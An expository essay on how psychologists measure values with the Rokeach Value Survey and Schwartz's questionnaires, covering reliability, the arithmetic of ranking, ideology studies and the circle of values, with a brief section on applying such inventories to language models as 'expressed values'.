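# Measuring human values with standardised inventories, and applying the inventories to language models

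## What a value is and what it takes to measure one

In psychology, a value is a belief about what is worth having or how one ought to behave, general enough to apply to many situations. Common examples are freedom, security, honesty and obedience. Psychologists measure values with inventories, which are fixed lists of goals and ways of behaving that respondents rank or rate individually. Two families of inventory have shaped most of the research. Milton Rokeach, an American social psychologist, developed his ranked lists at Michigan State University in the 1960s, and Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has developed rating questionnaires since the late 1980s. Researchers have used these inventories to compare countries and generations, to test whether an experiment or a television programme changes what people care about and, in recent years, to question the language models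 behind chatbots.

### Rokeach's definition

Much of the later work starts from a definition in Rokeach's book *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), which the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Values* entry quotes in full. Rokeach defines a value as a lasting belief that a certain way of behaving, or a certain end state of existence, is "personally or socially preferable" to its opposite. A value system is a lasting organisation of such beliefs by relative importance. Hollen's 1972 doctoral thesis, *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, which Rokeach supervised, used an earlier wording from 1968 that required the conduct or end state to be preferable both personally *and* socially. The 1973 wording also covers values that people hold for themselves without thinking that everybody should share them.

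The definition covers two kinds of value. A terminal value is a desired end state of existence, such as equality or a world at peace. An instrumental value is a desired way of behaving, such as being honest or ambitious. But in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which he wrote for the European Social Survey, Schwartz found no conceptual or empirical support for counting ways of behaving as values alongside goals. His own list of values includes helpfulness, but as a goal that people pursue.

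Rokeach used "belief" in a technical sense. In his part of *Attitudes*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Smith, he defines a belief as any simple proposition, conscious or unconscious, that an observer infers from what a person says or does and that could follow the words "I believe that". A psychologist therefore infers a value from an answer on a form or an action, rather than observing it directly.

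### What nearly all definitions share

By 1994 the field had settled on a good deal. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, found widespread agreement in the literature on five features. A value

1. is a belief,
2. concerns desirable end states or modes of conduct,
3. transcends specific situations,
4. guides how people select or evaluate behaviour, people and events, and
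5. has a place in an order of importance among other values, which together form a system of value priorities.

These features distinguish values from needs and narrow preferences. Schwartz counted security and independence as values, but excluded thirst and a preference for blue ties. Thirst lacks the first feature because it is a bodily state, not a belief about what is desirable. The preference for blue ties lacks the third because it concerns one kind of object and doesn't help anyone decide how to vote or whom to trust. Honesty has the third feature because it applies to work, sport, politics and dealings with strangers.

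Schwartz's later statements keep this core and add emotion. *Basic Human Values*, like the earlier survey proposal, describes values as beliefs tied to emotion. People who care about independence become aroused when something threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it. The proposal also lists a sixth feature, that the trade-off among values guides action, since any act usually touches several of them. Going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure, novelty and independence of mind. Knowing that someone values tradition therefore does little to predict whether she will go to church unless one also knows what she values more. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) again lists six features.

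### Attitudes, needs and traits

An attitude has a specific object. Rokeach and Smith define it as a fairly lasting organisation of beliefs around an object or situation that predisposes a person to respond in some preferential way. People have attitudes to a presidential candidate, the church or socialism. A value such as equality is a standard that someone might apply to all three.

This difference explains why Rokeach thought that people hold so many attitudes and so few values. Someone can form a separate attitude to every person, institution or public question they encounter, so attitudes multiply with experience. There are far fewer end states worth wanting and ways of behaving worth admiring, and each applies in many situations. In a 1970 conference paper, Rokeach credited a person with "many thousands of attitudes but only several dozens of values". The encyclopedia article estimates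 hundreds of attitudes, resting on tens of thousands of beliefs, and again only dozens of values. These figures are conjectures, but his argument depends only on values being far fewer than attitudes. He held that the small set of values determines many or all of a person's attitudes, and their behaviour as well, so if he was right, a short list of values could replace a very long opinion survey.

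In Hollen's account, people favour an object when they believe it helps them attain something they value, and turn against it when they believe it stands in the way. The best early evidence came from Woodruff and DiVesta, who in 1948 asked students whether colleges should abolish fraternities and sororities. The students' positions correlated at 0.80 with the sum of their beliefs about whether these societies served or blocked their values. That correlation is very high for social psychology, but both measures came from the same students answering questions about the same topic.

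Inferring a value from an attitude is unsafe, because the attitude also depends on what the person believes about the facts. Hollen cites a 1946 study by G. H. Smith on attitudes towards Russia. People who approved of the country said that people there could worship as they pleased, and people who disapproved denied it. Both groups valued religious freedom, but a researcher who knew only their opinions of Russia would have inferred that they held opposite values.

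Needs are closer to values than attitudes are, because Schwartz derives values from needs. In his 1994 account, individuals and groups face three universal requirements: the needs of the body, the coordination of social life, and the survival of the group. People turn these requirements into conscious goals, which they name so that they can communicate about them. Unlike a need, which exists whether or not anyone has words for it, a value is a goal that someone can name, defend and rank. Needs also limit what a society can teach. Schwartz and Bardi argued in 2001 that parents and teachers have to tolerate some emphasis on pleasure and excitement, even where it disrupts social functioning.

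A personality trait is a relatively stable pattern in how a person behaves, thinks and feels, whereas a value concerns what the person considers desirable. A timid person may prize daring, for example. Traits and values are still related to some extent. *The Big Five personality factors and personal values* compared 246 students' values with their scores on the five broad dimensions that personality psychologists commonly use. Agreeable students tended to give weight to benevolence and tradition, while students high in openness tended to favour self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found the links consistent and theoretically sensible but generally not large, so a personality test is a poor substitute for a value inventory.

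### The instrument before Rokeach

Psychologists could measure values well before the 1960s. In 1931 Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport published the test that became the Allport-Vernon Study of Values. According to Hollen, this test introduced an operational definition of value to social psychology. It measures how important six classes of values are to a person, relative to one another: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. The test prompted several studies that correlated people's scores with their attitudes. In 1933, for instance, Pintner compared college students' scores with their attitudes towards the church, prohibition and war. Most correlations in these studies were between 0.20 and 0.40, in the directions common sense would suggest.

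Six classes give only a coarse measure of a person's values. A high religious score doesn't show whether the student prizes salvation, obedience or forgiveness, which may conflict. Rokeach replaced the classes with 36 separately named values in two lists that respondents rank.

### Terms of measurement

An inventory can ask respondents to rank a whole list of values, so that only one can come first, or to rate each value separately, so that honesty and freedom can both get the top score. *Values Theory and Research*, an encyclopedia article, explains the case for ranking. Everyone is assumed to support every value on the list to some extent, so it is more informative to learn which value people put first when two conflict, as "broad-minded" and "obedient" do for someone with racist parents. Schwartz chose rating, arguing that people seldom weigh their values so precisely when they act, and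 that a rating scale, unlike a ranking, lets them mark a value as one they reject.

Ranking produces ipsative scores, which show how strongly a respondent holds a value relative to their other values, but not how strongly they hold it in absolute terms. Two people may both rank freedom first, even if one would go to prison for it and the other only prefers it to values they care little about.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or makes trivial changes to its wording. If a woman ranks honesty third on Monday and fifteenth a week later, and nothing has happened to her in between, the measurement is unreliable. The fault may lie in the test or in the respondent. Hollen's *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a study of Rokeach's scales, investigated vague names for the values and respondents' weak commitment to any system of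 personal values as possible causes. Rokeach suggested that consistency on retesting might be the minimum requirement for calling a predisposition enduring, and a value is by definition enduring. So when answers fail to repeat, the test may be bad, or there may be no stable value for it to measure.

Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is named for. A four-item battery by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart shows how an instrument can fall short. It sorted people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "postmaterialists", who put self-expression and quality of life first. According to Schwartz's survey proposal, Clarke and colleagues found in 1999 that replacing the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed the number of materialists. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment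 was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. To that extent, the battery was measuring the state of the economy rather than a deep-seated value.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts behaviour outside the questionnaire, for example whether people who rate protecting the environment highly also recycle. The evidence that value scores predict human behaviour is weak. *Values Theory and Research* concludes that research has never found a robust direct effect of values on behaviour, and notes that Hechter suggested in 1992 that social scientists stop using the term "values". Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, argues that values predict action when something brings them to mind, and probably do not otherwise. For instance, people who value loyalty and authority show more trust in government when the issue is defence spending, but not when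 it is health care. If this is right, a low correlation between scores and behaviour does not necessarily mean the inventory is invalid, since the value may not have come to mind. This also makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers specify in advance which situations should bring which values to mind.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that looks good. A respondent who cares little about equality may still rank it near the top because he expects the researcher to approve. Oyserman lists this as a general limit of self-report, along with doubt about whether people can make explicit judgements about what they value. Rokeach and Smith describe a person who conceals his idealisation of power from himself and turns it into ideals of charity and responsibility. Making the survey anonymous would not correct his answer, because he believes it.

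### Language models and "expressed" values

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text that a user or researcher supplies is called the prompt, and it can be a value questionnaire. Developers first train a model on a very large body of writing. They then usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. Fine-tuning can change how a model answers a questionnaire.

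Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model computes a score *z* for every candidate token, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If the model is rating honesty and "6" scores one unit higher than "5", the program picks "6" about 2.7 times as often at a temperature of 1. The ratio rises to about 7.4 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 1.6 at a temperature of 2. At zero the program always takes the highest-scoring candidate. Repeating the question at that setting will normally give the same rating each time, whether the lead is wide or narrow, so the size of the lead can't be inferred from the agreement.

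A model can therefore fill in any inventory, but inferring beliefs from its answers is harder to justify than it is for a person. Rokeach could assume that his respondents had beliefs and ask which ones. Whether a language model has beliefs at all is disputed, and a questionnaire cannot settle the question, because a program trained on human writing could produce a coherent ranking whether or not it has beliefs. Researchers so speak of a model's expressed values, meaning the value priorities shown in its answers or other text, and make no claim about inner states. If a model puts honesty first in 95 out of 100 rankings, honesty is its leading expressed value under that prompt and at that temperature.

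## The Rokeach Value Survey and the arithmetic of ranking

### How Rokeach arrived at 36 values

In the Rokeach Value Survey (RVS), people rank 18 terminal values and then 18 instrumental values. Rokeach had no theory of which types of value exist, so he gathered as many candidates as he could and cut them down, as he describes in *The Nature of Human Values*. He collected several hundred terminal values from the literature, his own list, about 30 graduate students in psychology and interviews with about 100 adults in Lansing, Michigan. For the instrumental values, he started from a published list of 555 words for personality traits and kept the 200 or so that people regard as favourable. He then kept one word from each group of near-synonyms and dropped words that people would feel immodest claiming for themselves, such as "brilliant".

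The cutting took several rounds. The first form, which Rokeach gave to students in the spring of 1966, had 12 values in each list. According to Hollen, Rokeach used pilot studies to remove values that correlated highly with one another, values that nearly everyone ranked near the top or the bottom, and values that did not separate known groups of students. A second form that autumn replaced five instrumental values (cooperative, forgiving, honorable, responsible and self-disciplined) with capable, careful, industrious, patient and practical. The final list restored forgiving and responsible and dropped careful, patient and practical. The final selection therefore depended a good deal on Rokeach's judgement, and it favours values on which Americans differ rather than those they share.

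The national surveys of 1968 to 1981 used these 18 terminal values: a comfortable life, an exciting life, a sense of accomplishment, a world at peace, a world of beauty, equality, family security, freedom, happiness, inner harmony, mature love, national security, pleasure, salvation, self-respect, social recognition, true friendship and wisdom.

The 18 instrumental values are ambitious, broadminded, capable, cheerful, clean, courageous, forgiving, helpful, honest, imaginative, independent, intellectual, logical, loving, obedient, polite, responsible and self-controlled.

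Each value has a short definition. Equality is "brotherhood and equal opportunity for all", and ambitious means hardworking and aspiring. Later copies differ slightly. A handout titled *Rokeach Values Survey* replaces happiness with health, and cheerful with loyal. Ranks from the two versions are not strictly comparable, because anyone who ranks health first pushes at least some of the other values down a place.

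### The task and the median rank

Respondents see each list in alphabetical order. WordDisk's *Rokeach Value Survey* quotes the 1973 book's instruction to arrange the values in order "of importance to YOU, as guiding principles in YOUR life". On the early forms, respondents wrote a 1 beside the most important value, crossed it off, then found the most important of the rest, and so on to the end of the list. One later form had each value on a gummed label, so people could rearrange the labels until they were satisfied with the order. The handout uses a shorter task, in which people tick five values in each list and rank only those five. This is easier, but it doesn't show how they would order the other 13.

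To describe a group, Rokeach took the median rank of each value, the rank that splits the group in half. He interpolated between whole ranks, which is why the medians have decimals. In 1970 he published a comparison of people who favoured different presidential candidates. Among the 273 supporters of Kennedy, the median rank was 3.4 for a world at peace, 6.2 for equality and 15.3 for an exciting life. Sorting the 18 medians gives a composite order for the group, from 1 to 18.

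A median rank can obscure disagreement within a sample. Rokeach found that students who attended church every week typically ranked salvation first, while those who went once a month, once a year or never typically ranked it last. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the median could fall almost anywhere between the two groups' rankings, where hardly anyone had placed salvation. The composite order also omits the distances between medians. Values with medians of 7.6 and 7.7 occupy separate places in it, just as values with medians of 4 and 9 might.

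### How well the rankings repeat

Rokeach measured reliability one person at a time. He had people rank the lists twice and computed the Spearman correlation between their two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

Here *d* is the number of places a value moved between the two sessions and *n* is the length of the list. Identical orders give a correlation of 1, and unrelated orders give a correlation near 0. Rokeach reported the median of these correlations.

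For the first 12-value form, 210 students repeated the task after seven weeks, and the median correlation between their two rankings was 0.65 for both lists. Hollen calculated that a student whose 12 values all moved three places would score 0.62, so 0.65 still allows considerable reshuffling. The 18-value lists were somewhat more stable. Over intervals of three to seven weeks, Rokeach reported medians close to 0.8 for terminal values and close to 0.7 for instrumental ones. On a list of 18, the correlation would be 0.8 if every value moved a little over three places, and 0.7 if every value moved four. The Allport-Vernon test, whose scores for each of six classes are based on many separate questions, reached 0.88 after two months.

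Rankings changed most in the middle of the list. In the first form, the terminal value a student had ranked first moved by a median of 0.55 places over the seven weeks, the sixth by 2.52 and the last by 0.33. Someone who ordered 12 values at random both times would show the opposite pattern, moving the top value by 5.5 places on average and the sixth by only 3. People seem to know what matters most and least to them, and to be less sure about the rest. Salvation was the most stable individual value, moving 0.48 places.

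Hollen expected clearer wording to improve reliability, so he tested a form with a defining phrase after each value. The terminal list showed no statistically significant improvement, and the instrumental list became significantly less reliable, with its median falling to 0.62. Five instrumental values had also been replaced, but this is not an obvious cause of the drop, since three of those removed had been the least stable on the old list. Hollen's explanation is that a bare word can be read unfavourably. A student who takes "clean" to mean fussy can put it last, but adding "neat and tidy" makes it sound attractive and therefore harder to rank. He offered this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it in any later experiment in his thesis.

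He also suggested that many people have no complete ranking of their values to report. A list of 18 contains 153 pairs, and few people have ever had to choose between wisdom and a world of beauty. He compared the task to ranking vegetables and ice-cream flavours on one scale. He concluded that the 12-value lists were good enough to tell groups apart but too unreliable for correlations across individuals. The same distinction makes sense for the longer lists, because random shifts in individual rankings largely cancel out in the median of several hundred people.

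### What follows from a fixed total

The ranks from 1 to 18 add up to 171 for every respondent. Suppose a woman moves equality from 11th place to 7th. The values that stood 7th, 8th, 9th and 10th must each drop one place. Equality gains four places, the other values lose a total of four, and the sum stays at 171. A researcher who analysed the values separately would record five changes, although the woman may have changed her mind about only one. This matters for experiments on value change, which Rokeach and his colleagues ran with the survey from 1966 onwards.

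The fixed total also constrains the correlations between values. Across respondents, the sum of the 18 ranks has a variance of zero because it never varies. The variance of a sum equals the 18 separate variances plus the covariances of all 18 × 17 = 306 ordered pairs. If every value has the same variance σ², and *r* is the average correlation between two different values, then

18σ² + 306*r*σ² = 0, and so *r* = −18/306 = −1/17, or about −0.06.

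In real data, the variances differ from value to value, but the average covariance is still negative. A correlation of −0.06 is negligible for a single pair, but it becomes a problem when a researcher tries to infer a structure from all the correlations together, as in factor analysis, which explains many correlations by a few underlying dimensions.

Suppose that nine of the terminal values are social and nine are personal, all have equal variance, and any two values in the same group correlate at 0.3. Each value's correlations with the other 17 must add up to −1. The eight correlations within its own group contribute 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the nine with the opposite group must add up to −3.4, an average of about −0.38. A factor analysis would then show a strong dimension with social values at one end and personal values at the other. The ranking format alone would produce this opposition, even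 if people who care a great deal about society also care a great deal about themselves.

Everyone who completes the ranking assigns the same 18 ranks, so factor analysis cannot find a general factor separating people who hold all values strongly from people who hold them all weakly, even if such people exist. The first 17 ranks also determine the eighteenth, so the correlation matrix has no inverse, which some standard methods of factor analysis need. Leaving out one value makes the computation possible, but the remaining 17 sets of ranks still come from forced choices.

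Because ranks are ipsative, they cannot show how strongly someone holds a value either. Unemployed workers who rank freedom tenth may care about it more than police officers who rank it first. If everyone in a country began to care twice as much about every value on the list, the country's rankings would not change. Researchers who want to compare strength directly need ratings, which have their own biases.

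### Freedom, equality and political ideology

Rokeach used the lists to build a model of politics with only two values, freedom and equality. He proposed that the main ideologies of the twentieth century differ in how highly they rank each one. Each value can be ranked high or low, which gives four combinations.

To test the model, Rokeach took 25,000-word samples from texts he regarded as typical of each ideology. Coders counted the favourable and unfavourable mentions of 17 terminal values, and he ranked the values by these counts.

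| Ideology | Prediction | Text | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialism | both high | several socialist writers | 1 | 2 |
| Communism | equality high, freedom low | Lenin's *Collected Works* | 17 | 1 |
| Capitalism | freedom high, equality low | Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative* | 1 | 16 |
| Fascism | both low | Hitler's *Mein Kampf* | 16 | 17 |

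The agreement is almost perfect, but the test was easy to pass. Rokeach already knew these ideologies when he built the model, and he chose the texts as clear examples of them. The writings of a few famous authors are also weak evidence about voters.

His survey evidence about ordinary people is more mixed. In 1968 he published 444 students' rankings of the 12-value list. Ten of the students had taken part in civil rights demonstrations, and as a group they put freedom first and equality third. The 320 who sympathised but had not taken part put them first and sixth, and the 114 who did not sympathise put them second and eleventh. The three groups therefore differed widely in how they ranked equality but very little in how they ranked freedom.

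He also compared four groups in a Midwestern city, again with 12 values:

| Group | Number | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 50 | 1 | 12 |
| Unemployed white people | 141 | 3 | 9 |
| Unemployed Black people | 28 | 10 | 1 |
| Calvinist students | 75 | 8 | 9 |

Here the groups clearly differ, including in how they rank freedom. But read literally, the model would put the unemployed Black respondents with Lenin and the Calvinist students with Hitler. It is more plausible that the Black respondents ranked equality high because it was the most urgent demand of Black Americans in the 1960s, and that the students ranked both freedom and equality low because they put religious values first. Anyone who cares most about salvation, family or friendship will rank both lower, whatever their politics. The model therefore works better for political writers, whose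 subject is freedom and equality, than for people who care most about other things.

The word "equality" was also especially charged in the United States at the time, when it stood for one side in a struggle over race. It is a good marker of political divisions in 1960s America, but not necessarily in countries or decades with different conflicts.

### Did American values change between 1968 and 1981?

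Equality was also central to a dispute about national trends. The National Opinion Research Center had a national sample of Americans rank both lists in 1968 and again in 1971. The Institute for Social Research repeated the terminal list in 1974 and 1981. Inglehart, who devised the "materialist" and "postmaterialist" categories, compared the four sets of rankings in 1985 and concluded that they were remarkably stable. Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach (1989), in *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981*, reanalysed the same data and found that equality had fallen more than any other value.

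These findings are compatible, as the formula for the Spearman correlation shows. If one value falls from 5th place to 12th, the seven values it passes each rise by one, and the other ten stay where they are, the squared changes in rank add up to 49 + 7 = 56. The correlation between the old order and the new is then 1 − 336/5814, or 0.94, so the order as a whole is very stable even though one value has fallen sharply.

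The national order can also stay stable while individual Americans change their priorities, because people who move equality up can cancel out people who move it down. The changes that did occur could still be important. A fall in equality has more political meaning than a fall of the same size in "a world of beauty", because equality is the value that had separated supporters of civil rights from opponents.

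The case for change also has weaknesses. Some value must fall the most in any comparison of two surveys, so the fall counts as evidence only if it is larger than chance would produce. With 1,400 people in each survey and ranks that typically vary by about five places, a shift of half a place in the average rank exceeds ordinary sampling error. The change of fieldwork organisation between 1971 and 1974 is a harder problem, because any shift between those years could partly reflect differences in how the two organisations drew their samples or ran their interviews.

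Even a real fall would only be a fall relative to the other values, which limits Inglehart's conclusion as much as Rokeach's. I still side with Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach on the main point, because an average over 18 values is a poor guide to whether a particular one has changed.

### Criticisms of the list

A ranking can only order what is on the list, so the choice of the 36 values matters more than it would in a questionnaire with independent ratings. Braithwaite and Law (1985) pointed out that researchers had used the survey widely for a decade with little attempt to check its coverage. Their own data gave qualified support for that coverage. The main gaps were physical well-being and individual rights, but thrift and a carefree life were also missing. The later version, which replaces happiness with health, partly fills the first gap. The lack of rights is a bigger problem for the two-value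 model, because a person who cares about fair trials or privacy has to express this through "freedom" or leave it out.

Braithwaite and Law also wanted several items for each value, and ratings instead of ranks. When a single item measures a value, a respondent who reads one word in an unusual way can move that value several places. In Rokeach's defence, ranking 36 values is already demanding, and three items for each would mean 108, which people could rate but could hardly rank.

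In *Multiple interpretations of the rokeach value survey*, Gibbins and Walker asked whether people who rank the same word are ranking the same thing. The gloss for equality allows different readings. One respondent may think of brotherhood between races and another of equal opportunity in business, and both may rank equality third. Two people with the same convictions may also rank a word differently because it brings different things to mind. This may partly explain Lenin's low score for freedom, if the freedom he attacked was one he considered a privilege of the propertied classes.

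Rokeach's group noticed the problem early. *The Meaning and Ranking of Values* (Homant, 1967), a Michigan State University thesis, examined the associations that the value words call up and their connotations, which Homant measured by having people rate the words on scales between opposites. The glosses were another attempt to fix the meanings, but they did not make the answers more repeatable in Hollen's test. The harm from ambiguity depends on who is being compared. If people within one group read "equality" in different ways at random, the median becomes less precise but remains usable, but if conservatives and liberals read it differently as groups, part of the difference between their medians comes from how they understand the word.

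The last criticism concerns how the values are grouped. Rokeach divided terminal values into personal and social ones, and instrumental values into those concerned with morality and those concerned with competence. If people's values cluster this way, factor analysis should recover these groups, or at least the same factors each time, but it has not. WordDisk lists several attempts that had no consistent success, including those by Feather and Peay in 1975 and Johnston in 1995. Rokeach's own analysis gave seven factors, each of which set some values against others, as in "immediate versus delayed gratification". Forced ranking itself tends to produce such oppositions. Pack, who gave five value inventories to 208 college students in Vancouver, altered the format of Rokeach's lists to reduce this effect before looking for factors.

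Rokeach could fairly reply that he had designed the list this way. He had removed values that correlated highly with one another, so few clusters would remain. But if the 36 values do not reduce to a few dimensions, a researcher has to treat them as 36 separate measurements, each resting on a single item, and has no theory to predict which should rise or fall together.

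## Schwartz's questionnaires and the circle of values

Rokeach listed 36 separate values but did not explain which should rise or fall together. Schwartz set out to explain this. According to *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types* (de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues, 2022), he at first drew heavily on both Rokeach's theorising and his lists. Names such as equality, a world at peace, honest and obedient reappear in Schwartz's questionnaire. He also kept the idea that values are guiding principles in a person's life and are ordered by importance.

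Rokeach started by collecting names of values and pruning the list. Schwartz instead started by asking what kinds of goal people in every society have to pursue, then looked for names of values that express each kind. He grouped values by the motive behind them. Creativity and freedom, for example, go together because someone who pursues either wants to think and act independently.

### Dropping the terminal-instrumental split

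Schwartz's first questionnaire still had two lists, with 30 values phrased as nouns and 26 as adjectives, so he could check whether people treated end states and ways of behaving as different kinds of values. If they did, values from the same list should have clustered together in their answers. His 1994 article reports no sign of this in 97 samples. Some earlier studies had found a separation, which he attributed to respondents using the rating scale differently on the two lists.

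Schwartz also cites a 1989 study by Weishut, who asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 89 values. Sixteen of these appeared in both noun and adjective form, as "honesty" and "honest" would. The two forms had virtually the same importance ratings and virtually the same correlations with the teachers' attitudes and backgrounds. This is a fairly weak test of the distinction between terminal and instrumental values, since changing the grammar leaves most of the meaning intact. But Rokeach accepted that people can treat any terminal value as a means to another, and factor analyses of his own survey had given the distinction little support. Schwartz replaced "mode of conduct or end state" with the single word "goals", and his later questionnaires have only one list.

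### Ten values and two oppositions

The theory of 1992 and 1994 has ten values, each defined by its central goal.

| Value | Central goal | Examples from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | creativity, freedom |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | pleasure, enjoying life |
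| Achievement | success by the standards of one's society | ambitious, successful |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | authority, wealth |
| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self | national security, social order |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | obedient, politeness |
| Tradition | commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble |
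| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is often in contact with | helpful, honest |
| Universalism | tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | equality, protecting the environment |

Schwartz derived each value from one or more of the three requirements described earlier: the needs of the body, the coordination of social life and the survival of the group. Hedonism comes only from bodily needs and tradition only from group survival, while benevolence comes from all three. In his account, universalism emerges when people deal with outsiders, recognise that groups depend on one another and notice that natural resources are scarce.

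The theory's main claim is that acting on one of the ten values helps or hinders the pursuit of others. Someone striving for personal success often has to pass over people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Someone who follows inherited customs has less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Power and achievement are compatible because both involve social superiority and esteem.

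Schwartz arranged the values in a circle so that adjacent values share a motive and values on opposite sides conflict. The order is self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and back to self-direction. Tradition shares a wedge with conformity but lies further from the centre.

Most of the circle falls into four higher-order groups, which form two oppositions:

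- Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition).
- Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence).

Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. According to Schwartz's proposal for the European Social Survey, it was closer to openness in about 75% of more than 200 samples.

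Unlike a plain list of values, the circle also implies that if a variable such as age is related to one value, its correlations with the others should rise and fall in order around the circle. In a representative Italian sample of 5,867 people, age correlated at −0.35 with hedonism, −0.24 with achievement, −0.07 with power and +0.24 with security. The correlation stayed near that level for conformity and tradition, fell to 0.14 for benevolence and 0.13 for universalism, and became negative again for self-direction (−0.16) and stimulation (−0.29). These correlations are modest, but they closely follow the predicted pattern.

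### From ten values to 19

Schwartz had always held that the ten values divide up a continuum, much as colour names divide up the spectrum, and that someone might find better places to cut. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, cut it into 19. Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition stay whole, though with somewhat narrower definitions in places. The other six split:

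- self-direction into thought and action,
- power into dominance over people and control of resources,
- security into personal and societal,
- conformity into following rules and not upsetting people,
- benevolence into caring and dependability,
- universalism into concern for justice, protection of nature and tolerance.

The remaining two of the 19 values are face and humility. Face means protecting one's public image and lies between power and security on the circle. Humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence. The older questionnaires counted humility as part of tradition, although the definition of tradition did not mention it.

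Dividing a broad value into narrower ones can show which part is responsible for a correlation. A study in Italy, Spain and Germany separated the two kinds of security and found that people who valued a stable society tended to expect harm from immigration, but valuing one's own safety did not predict that view. With a single security score, a researcher could easily have attributed the correlation to fear for personal safety.

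### The questionnaires

Schwartz and his colleagues have measured these values with several instruments, which differ mainly in length and in how directly they ask.

| Questionnaire | Items | What respondents judge | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) | 56 or 57 | importance, from −1 to 7 | "Social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)" |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) | 40 | likeness to oneself, six options | "He likes to take risks. He is always looking for adventures." |
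| European Social Survey form | 21 | likeness to oneself, six options | "Having a good time is important to him. He likes to 'spoil' himself." |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | likeness to oneself, six options | "Being wealthy is important to him" (wording of its 2012 forerunner) |

On the SVS, 7 means a value is of supreme importance, 6 very important, 3 important and 0 not important, while −1 means it is opposed to the respondent's values. The scale has more points for distinguishing important values because people consider most values important. Before rating the rest of each list, respondents choose and rate their most and least important values, which gives them reference points for the other ratings. Scoring uses only the 46 items whose meanings have proved nearly the same across countries.

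Elderly people and those with little schooling found the SVS hard because they had to give numerical ratings to abstract nouns. The PVQ replaces the nouns with short portraits of people and asks, "How much like you is this person?" Schwartz's team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, to keep their attention on the one goal it describes. With the reverse comparison, they might think of many other things about themselves, fail to find them in the portrait and overlook the similarity.

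The European Social Survey had room for only 21 items, so its version of the questionnaire has three items for universalism and two for each other value. Schwartz estimated that it would take five or six minutes to complete. The 57-item version of 2012 cut each portrait to a single sentence, and after two revisions it became the PVQ-RR. The PVQ-RR has three items for each of the 19 values, according to *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a study that compares a chatbot's guesses about people's values with their own answers.

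The PVQ's portraits and the SVS's abstract nouns seem to measure much the same thing. When Israeli students completed both questionnaires, their two scores for the same value correlated between 0.44 (conformity) and 0.70 (stimulation). Each value correlated more strongly with itself across the two questionnaires than with any of the other nine values. PVQ scores are also reasonably stable, with retest correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 after two weeks in Israel and 0.62 to 0.82 after six weeks in Germany. These figures aren't directly comparable with Rokeach's medians of about 0.7 and 0.8, because Rokeach correlated each person's two rankings, whereas the PVQ correlations measure how well people keep their places relative to one another on a single value.

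### Centring

Some people rate nearly everything as important, and others keep to the middle of the scale. To remove this difference, a researcher subtracts each respondent's average over all items:

centred score = mean rating of the value's items − mean rating of all items

Suppose Anna and Ben complete the PVQ, scored so that 6 means "very much like me". Anna averages 5.7 on the benevolence items and 5.0 across all items. Ben averages 4.9 on the benevolence items and 3.5 across all items. Subtracting each person's overall average gives centred benevolence scores of 0.7 for Anna and 1.4 for Ben. Ben therefore gives benevolence a higher priority relative to his other values than Anna does, although he rates it lower.

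The European Social Survey prints the answers in the opposite direction, with 1 for "very much like me", so analysts must reverse them if they want a high score to mean high importance. For correlations with other variables, Schwartz prefers to leave the ratings as they are and control statistically for each person's overall mean, which serves the same purpose.

Centring assumes that Anna's high average reflects a habit of answering. If she really does care more than Ben about nearly everything, centring removes a true difference between them. Centred scores are therefore relative, like ranks. When each value has the same number of items, every respondent's centred scores add up to zero, which brings back the built-in negative correlations of a ranking.

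### How correlations become a circle

The circle is a hypothesis about which values people tend to rate alike. Schwartz tested it with multidimensional scaling, a technique that turns a table of correlations into a map. The 56 items of the SVS form 1,540 pairs, each with a correlation across respondents. A computer program places the items as points on a plane and moves them until, as nearly as possible, pairs with higher correlations are closer together than pairs with lower ones.

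Among the Israeli students, power on the PVQ correlated at 0.60 with power on the SVS, at 0.39 with achievement, which is next to power on the circle, and at −0.43 with universalism, which is on the far side. A map drawn from such correlations has to put power near achievement and far from universalism.

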